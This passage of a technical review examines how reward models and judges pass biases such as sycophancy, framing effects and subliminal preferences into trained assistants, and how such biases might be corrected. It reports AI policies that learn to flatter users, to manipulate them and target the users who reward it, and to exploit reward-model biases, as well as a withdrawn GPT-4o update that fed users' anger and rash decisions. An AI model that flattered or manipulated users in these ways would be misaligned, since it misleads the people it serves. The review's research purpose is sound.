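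Two other papers make it more plausible that a policy would learn to do this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally describes systems that can change what a person wants. Under its definition, there is an incentive to push someone towards a particular set of preferences if every optimal policy makes those preferences the most likely outcome, and leaving the person alone would not. In the tomato example the reward model stays fixed and only the conversation changes, but the policy similarly gains from choosing the conditions under which it is scored.

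*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users led to manipulation. The results suggest that this could happen even if only a very small share of users rewarded it, because the policy could learn to target those users. To do so, it would have to identify them from the conversation.

All of these training experiments used simulated users, who may respond differently from real ones. Kirk and colleagues found that people and models made each other more sycophantic from one turn to the next, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at the next turn. A policy trained with simulated users could therefore learn from conversations in which agreeing has quite different effects than it would with people.

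### Traits that travel through a judge's scores

Agreement is visible in a reply, but Kim and Choi (2026) found in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge can pass on a preference even when the text it scores has no apparent connection with that preference. They trained two small language models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the starting model, given a preference for one animal by either a system prompt such as "You love elephants" or fine-tuning. The rules barred the animals' names from the lists. The model in training received neither the judge's prompt nor any text from the judge, and learned only from the scores, through GRPO.

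Training can change a model's preference between animals for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference, so each experiment used two runs from the same starting point with judges that preferred different animals. After 80 steps, the researchers compared how the two models' preferences between those animals had changed. They tried 48 combinations of model, animals, type of list and type of judge, and dropped two in which the starting model broke the rules too often. In 17 of the other 46, the preference moved towards the judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5%. The shifts were small, and a fairly typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the runs.

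The judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Reinforcing some of the favored lists also happened to shift the model's weights towards the same animal. As with agreement, the change depends on a covariance with the reward, but here the reward covaries with a list's effect on the model rather than with anything a reader would notice.

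To check that the scores caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and trained on the average, which removed only the difference between the judges' scores. The transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested, although the models changed as much overall as before. The difference between the judges' scores had made up only a few percent of the variation in the reward.

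Mentioning the animal in the judge's prompt was sometimes enough to transfer the preference. The wording "You love" transferred it in five of six combinations, "You hate" in three and "You have read about" in two. An irrelevant remark in a judge's instructions could therefore affect the policy without any visible sign in its replies.

The effect seems to depend on a close match between the models. The researchers detected no transfer in any single combination when the judge came from a different model family or was a larger model with eight billion parameters. Their judge's score was the log-probability it assigned to the list, rather than a rating in the usual sense. Ordinary replies and ratings might carry more or less of a preference.

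They repeated the test with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of the twelve combinations showed a transfer at the end of training, but in two of those six it ran opposite to the judge's preference. Where the probabilities of the model's answers to questions about its own manner shifted toward the judge's preference, they shifted by at most one percentage point. The effect is small, but the developer would have had no reason to check lists of invented words for it.

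### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger and rash decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published that month, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

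On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 1.0 higher than corrections. If the main reward gets 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the combined reward favors corrections by 0.2. If the split is 60% and 40%, it favors agreement by 0.1. Suppose also that the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time. Optimisation at strength 4 would lower that rate to 16% in the first case and raise it to 39% in the second, although only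 the weights differ.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. The new model did well on automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If people reward agreement when they rate replies, a model that has learned to agree will tend to do well in such a trial.

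The case is consistent with the idea that biased feedback produces a sycophantic assistant, and with the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts. But it can't isolate either effect, because the update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how strongly the thumbs signal favored agreement or how much weight the signal had. To find out what the signal contributed, the company would have to train the same update without it, then compare the two models on identical conversations in which the user is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

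## Reducing framing effects in rewards and training

A developer who finds a framing effect can change the preference data, correct the reward model or change how the policy learns from the reward model's scores. Changing the data removes the problem earliest but requires retraining the reward model. Correcting a finished reward model takes less work, and changing the policy's training can help even if the reward model stays biased. Few studies have tested any of these methods on framing effects. Most of the evidence concerns related biases, such as a bias toward long replies, and not all of it applies to framing.

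### Adding counterexamples to the preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that reward models may score too highly: flattery, length, list-like structure, jargon and vagueness. They first examined 2,500 preference pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four reward models they tested. When only one reply in a pair used a list, that reply was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

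The researchers then had GPT-4o write versions of the same reply with more or less of one feature, such as jargon or length. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%. One plausible reason is that jargon in ordinary replies often comes with expertise, so a model learns to reward jargon even when a rewrite adds nothing else.

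Their remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, starts from pairs in which neither reply has the feature. GPT-4o adds the feature to the rejected reply, and the label stays the same. The researchers fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | How often the model chose the version with more of it | How often the model disagreed with people |
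|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, and treating length, jargon and vagueness together lowered it by about 0.9%.

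The new pairs always put the feature in the losing reply, so they train the model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. That helps if the model favors the feature too much. But the models already chose structured replies about as often as people did, and flattering ones less often, so the training left them choosing both less often than people did. A developer should compare the model's choices with people's before adding counterexamples.

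These are features of the reply, and all the queries were single-turn, so the study doesn't test framing directly. A developer could apply the same idea to frames by adding an irrelevant remark about the user to the conversation history of a labelled pair, while keeping both replies and the label. The randomly added identity sentences described earlier worked much like this, though they helped less with sentences that weren't in the training data. For opinions, the added remark should support the better reply as often as the worse one, so that agreeing with the user no longer predicts which reply is preferred.

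The method can't correct labels that were already wrong. If annotators rewarded agreement because they shared the user's mistake, copying their choices into new conversations would spread the error. The developer would need labels from independent annotators instead.

### Pairs that differ over several turns

MUSIC, a method by Li and colleagues, adds pairs of simulated conversations in which one is deliberately made worse. It continues the opening of an existing conversation twice, for up to five turns. In the better branch, the assistant answers the user's message. In the worse branch, it first makes up a similar but different request, then answers that one well. The transcript leaves out the made-up request, so the answer follows the user's original message. For instance, if the user asks how to freeze lasagne, the reply might give good instructions for reheating it.

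In three-turn tests, choosing replies with the reward model trained on these pairs produced better conversations than using one trained without them, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The advantage held with two, four or eight candidates per turn and generally grew with the number of candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the training conversations, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to its preferences. Li and colleagues did not collect human judgments or train a policy.

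MUSIC addresses multi-turn quality, not framing. The replies in the two branches differ in quality, and no pair keeps the replies the same while changing an irrelevant part of the history. A reward model could therefore learn everything in this data and still score a reply lower because the user said they were a woman.

The pairs compare conversations with different histories, so they may help with the arbitrary score levels that a policy trained over several turns could exploit. But the simulated user responds to each branch separately and may sound less satisfied after bad answers, so the reward model could learn to score a conversation by the user's mood. Li and colleagues didn't test for this.

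### Correcting a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases without retraining. Besides the pull towards a user's wrong answer, they found four other biases in their five reward models:

- Length: four newer models penalized long correct answers, while an older one, based on DeBERTa, favored them.
- Uncertainty: beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made the models choose it over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often on average.
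- Position: accuracy depended on where the correct option stood in the user's list.
- Style: scores rose or fell slightly with how much a reply resembled the writing of particular language models.

Position and agreement with the user are framing effects, while the other biases concern the reply itself.

The correction works on the reward model's internal state at the end of the text, a long list of numbers *h*. For uncertainty, the researchers collected the states for answers with and without the hedge, averaged each set and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction *p* that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed the part of every state that lay along it:

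$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The method needed only about 500 to 1,200 examples from each dataset. It worked very well for uncertainty. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model, to between −4 and +2. The method also reduced length bias. Before the correction, one model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% when it was long. Afterward, the figures were 82% and 76%. The older model's position bias shrank a lot, but the position bias of several newer models barely changed.

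Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Using the length correction in best-of-N selection with 64 candidates raised accuracy on school mathematics slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the correction held up under at least this form of optimisation.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

The same method mostly replaced one error with another when applied to agreement with the user. In the table, harmful agreement means that a user's wrong suggestion overturned a right answer, and helpful agreement means that a correct suggestion fixed a wrong one.

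| Reward model and test | Harmful agreement, before and after | Helpful agreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

A little algebra shows why. In most reward models the last step is linear, so the score is *w* · *h* plus a constant, where *w* is a fixed list of weights. Removing the direction *p* changes the score to

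$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

If *p* stands for agreement, the correction lowers the score by the same amount for each unit of agreement in every conversation. Suppose an agreeing reply scores 2.3, a disagreeing one scores 2.0, and the correction subtracts 0.8 from the first. The disagreeing reply now scores 0.5 higher, which is the right result only if the user is wrong. Like the agreement penalty discussed earlier, the correction requires information about which beliefs are false, and a single direction for agreement doesn't contain it.

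The formula also suggests that the correction may not undo changes in ranking caused by frames such as the user's race or gender. If *p* stands for "the user is a woman", it should be about equally present in the internal state for every reply to that user. The correction would then subtract about the same amount from every score, which would remove a shift shared by all the replies but leave their order unchanged. Fein and colleagues didn't test identity, so this is an inference from how the method works.

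Style's effect on scores is hard to remove for another reason. Fein and colleagues argue that no single correction can remove it, because style is tied to content and affects the score differently from prompt to prompt. The average correlation between scores and resemblance to a given language model was only about 0.1, though some individual models reached 0.2 to 0.4.

### What ordinary training did with a biased reward

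Demir and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and altered what the policy learned from it. Their study is the closest to a full test of how a framing effect in the scores reaches a trained assistant, but it starts from a finished reward model and does not examine the annotators.

Identical replies scored about 0.24 points higher on average under a white or male prompt, though the amount depended on which prompt the reply had been written for. The researchers treat this dependence as a bonus of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when a reply is scored under the prompt it was written for.

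The 0.24 shifts the reward for every reply to a prompt equally, so only the bonus affects GRPO training. The bonus varies with what the reply contains, and it rewards the policy for tailoring its replies to the user's race or gender even when neither is relevant.

To see whether a policy would learn this, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting assistant treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using only pairs from their set of 2,582 in which race or gender should make no difference.

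After this training, the assistant's replies to other prompts scored higher, but it treated the groups less alike. In one test, the reward model scored replies written for the group in the prompt alongside replies written for the other group, with the words for race or gender swapped. The two sets of scores were nearly the same before training, but afterwards the replies written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher. The gap between groups also grew on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

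Ratings by three language-model judges showed the same pattern in longer replies. The judges rated whether a reply's advice, tone and assumptions about ability would have been the same for the other group, and whether it made needless remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO lowered the scores on all four measures. Individual ratings are noisy because the judges saw each reply without the other group's version, and their agreement was only modestly above chance (a kappa of 0.26). Averages over many replies are more reliable.

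### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Ordinary GRPO never compares replies to the two prompts in a matched pair, so it does not discourage the policy from treating them differently. Demir and colleagues tried four additions to GRPO that discourage this difference in treatment.

At each position in a reply, Response Matching compares the policy's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same text so far. Training then penalizes the average difference. This discourages even harmless differences, such as "he" versus "she", yet it can miss large differences between replies. Once a reply has mentioned gender inclusivity, the policy will predict more of the same under either prompt, so a difference at a few early tokens, which adds little to the average, can change the whole reply.

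In one example, users asked about the role of a male or female change management executive. The answer about the man said his job was to reduce disruption and manage risk, while the answer about the woman called her a "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". The measured difference in token probabilities was tiny, but the judges gave the pair 27 out of 100.

Reward Symmetrization scores each reply twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt after swapping words such as "she" and "he". It uses the average as the reward, so a reply that scores well only under its own prompt gets a lower reward. However, the method doesn't require the two scores to be close. A reply that scores 10 and 2 averages 6 and still beats one that scores 5 and 5.

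Reward Expectation Matching compares the two groups of replies instead. If replies to prompt *x* average more than replies to prompt *x′*, it adjusts the reward for each reply to *x* in proportion to that gap:

$$\text{adjusted reward}_i = \text{GRPO reward}_i - \alpha\,(\bar r - \bar r')(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here *r̄* and *r̄′* are the two averages and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The researchers leave reply *i* out of its own group's average so that it can't influence the gap used to judge it. With α at 0.1 and a gap of 1 point, a reply 2 points above its group's average loses 0.2 points if it is in the higher-scoring group and gains 0.2 if it is in the lower-scoring group. The gap can therefore close because the lower-scoring group's replies improve or because the higher-scoring group's replies get worse.

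This comparison is unreliable because the two averages come from different prompts. If the reward model adds 0.24 to every score under the male prompt, equally good replies will differ in score by 0.24, and the correction will push the men's replies to be worse and the women's to be better.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids the problem by scoring both sets of replies under one prompt. Under the woman's prompt, it compares the replies written for her with those written for the man, after swapping the gendered words. It then does the same under the man's prompt. With *y* and *y′* for replies written for *x* and *x′*, and τ for the word swap, training minimises

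$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Each bracket contains the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so anything the reward model adds to all replies to that prompt cancels. The invented averages below show the difference this makes.

| Policy | Replies written for | Score under the woman's prompt | Score under the man's prompt |
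|---|---|---|---|
| Treats both alike | Women | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| | Men | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Tailors its replies | Women | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| | Men | 1.60 | 2.24 |

The simpler method compares 2.00 with 2.24 for both policies, so it doesn't distinguish them. Scoring under one prompt gives gaps of zero for the first policy and 0.4 under each prompt for the second. The second policy is the one that needs correcting.

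This works only if the word swap is reliable. Demir and colleagues used fixed rules that handle most pronouns and leave phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged, but the rules don't change names, and they also swap words about other people in the reply. A language model could do better, but it would take a lot of compute because the swap runs on every reply during training.

### Results for invariance and quality

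All four methods scored about the same as ordinary GRPO on prompts that didn't involve a person. This suggests the methods don't reduce quality much, but the reward model used in training also produced the scores, so they aren't independent evidence.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching did best in longer replies. Its remaining faults were mostly needless remarks or disclaimers, not different advice. Reward Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but added whole paragraphs about race or gender, possibly because such paragraphs score well under both prompts. Response Matching did well when the model only had to choose an answer, but much worse when it had to write one. BBQ, a common multiple-choice test of social bias, didn't distinguish between the methods. Even ordinary GRPO looked unbiased on it, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

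None of the methods kept the assistant as even-handed as it was before GRPO. With the best method, replies written for the group in the prompt still outscored the swapped replies by 0.41 to 0.97 points on average, equivalent to a 60% to 73% chance of being preferred. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 narrowed the gap on DiscrimEval but lowered both the reward and the judges' scores.

The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and two comparisons (black with white, and female with male). The extra objectives might work differently for frames that can't be changed with a simple word swap, such as a user's opinion or an earlier exchange.

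### Cases where race or gender matters

A policy trained only on pairs that deserve the same answer might learn to ignore race and gender everywhere. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that also included questions where the answer should differ and questions that involved no person. They applied Reward Symmetrization or Transformed Reward Expectation Matching only to the pairs that deserved the same answer, and used ordinary GRPO for the rest.

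On questions where the answer should differ, the judges' scores fell under ordinary GRPO but stayed near their starting level under the other two methods. Assistants trained with those two methods used relevant information about the user as much as the one trained with ordinary GRPO. They also scored higher on borderline questions, such as what gift to buy, whether the judges were looking for equal or tailored answers.

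The multiple-choice results were less encouraging. Models trained with Transformed Reward Expectation Matching answered fewer questions correctly when the groups should be treated differently, and the gap on DiscrimEval ended as large as under ordinary GRPO. The method therefore preserved useful adaptation in longer replies but lost some of its gains in even-handedness once the training data became more varied.

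### When one bias replaces another

The paragraphs about race and gender that appeared under Reward Symmetrization may be an example of a wider problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one bias can push the policy towards another that the reward model also scores highly.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with GRPO, with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every token in a reply. The table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the strongest penalty.

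| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty made replies shorter, as intended, but the assistant also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty hadn't changed confidence or accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly.

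Lamparth and colleagues explain this through hedging. Phrases such as "I may be wrong" add length, and reward models tend to score responses lower for including them. Both effects push a policy trained to be brief to drop these phrases. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, or show how much of the fall in accuracy came from overconfidence and how much from having fewer words in which to work out an answer.

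Tests on a fixed set of replies can easily miss such a change. A correction can remove the link between length and score in those replies but leave the reward for confidence unchanged. The trained policy then writes shorter, more confident replies than those in the test. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on the fixed set can rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, correction and test data and differ only in the starting policy. The outcomes are a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection.

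An earlier length correction reduced bias across prompts but not within them. Lamparth and colleagues found that it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled replies to many prompts. But best-of-N compares replies to a single prompt, and within single prompts the four newer reward models penalized length after the correction. In three of them, this penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length.

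They also reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. Twelve of the evaluations showed better results from the optimised policy but did not include checks for a stated set of other biases. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, improved results for four of five reward models in a new test.

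### How to check a correction

Lamparth and colleagues propose four steps for anyone who claims to have reduced a bias:

1. Optimise a policy against the corrected reward, with best-of-N or a short training run, and measure the quality of the replies it produces.
2. Measure other features of those replies as well, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how far apart the scores are before and after the correction.
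4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and check that the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary level of scores for each prompt.

The third step matters because a correction can shrink the scores without changing how the replies rank. In one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average lead of good replies over bad ones from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy hardly changed. With a penalty for moving away from the base policy, as in the earlier calculations, dividing every score by four has the same effect as dividing the optimisation strength by four. The trained policy could then look less biased only because it learned less from the reward. This affects GRPO less because it rescales each group's rewards.

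For a framing effect, the developer would also give the optimised policy both halves of each matched pair and compare its replies. Demir and colleagues did this, and found the new paragraphs about race and gender by rating tone and needless remarks. But they used only one starting policy and didn't report changes in confidence or sycophancy. Even a correction that passes all four steps is safe only for the features someone measured, because the policy may have moved towards a feature that nobody thought to measure.
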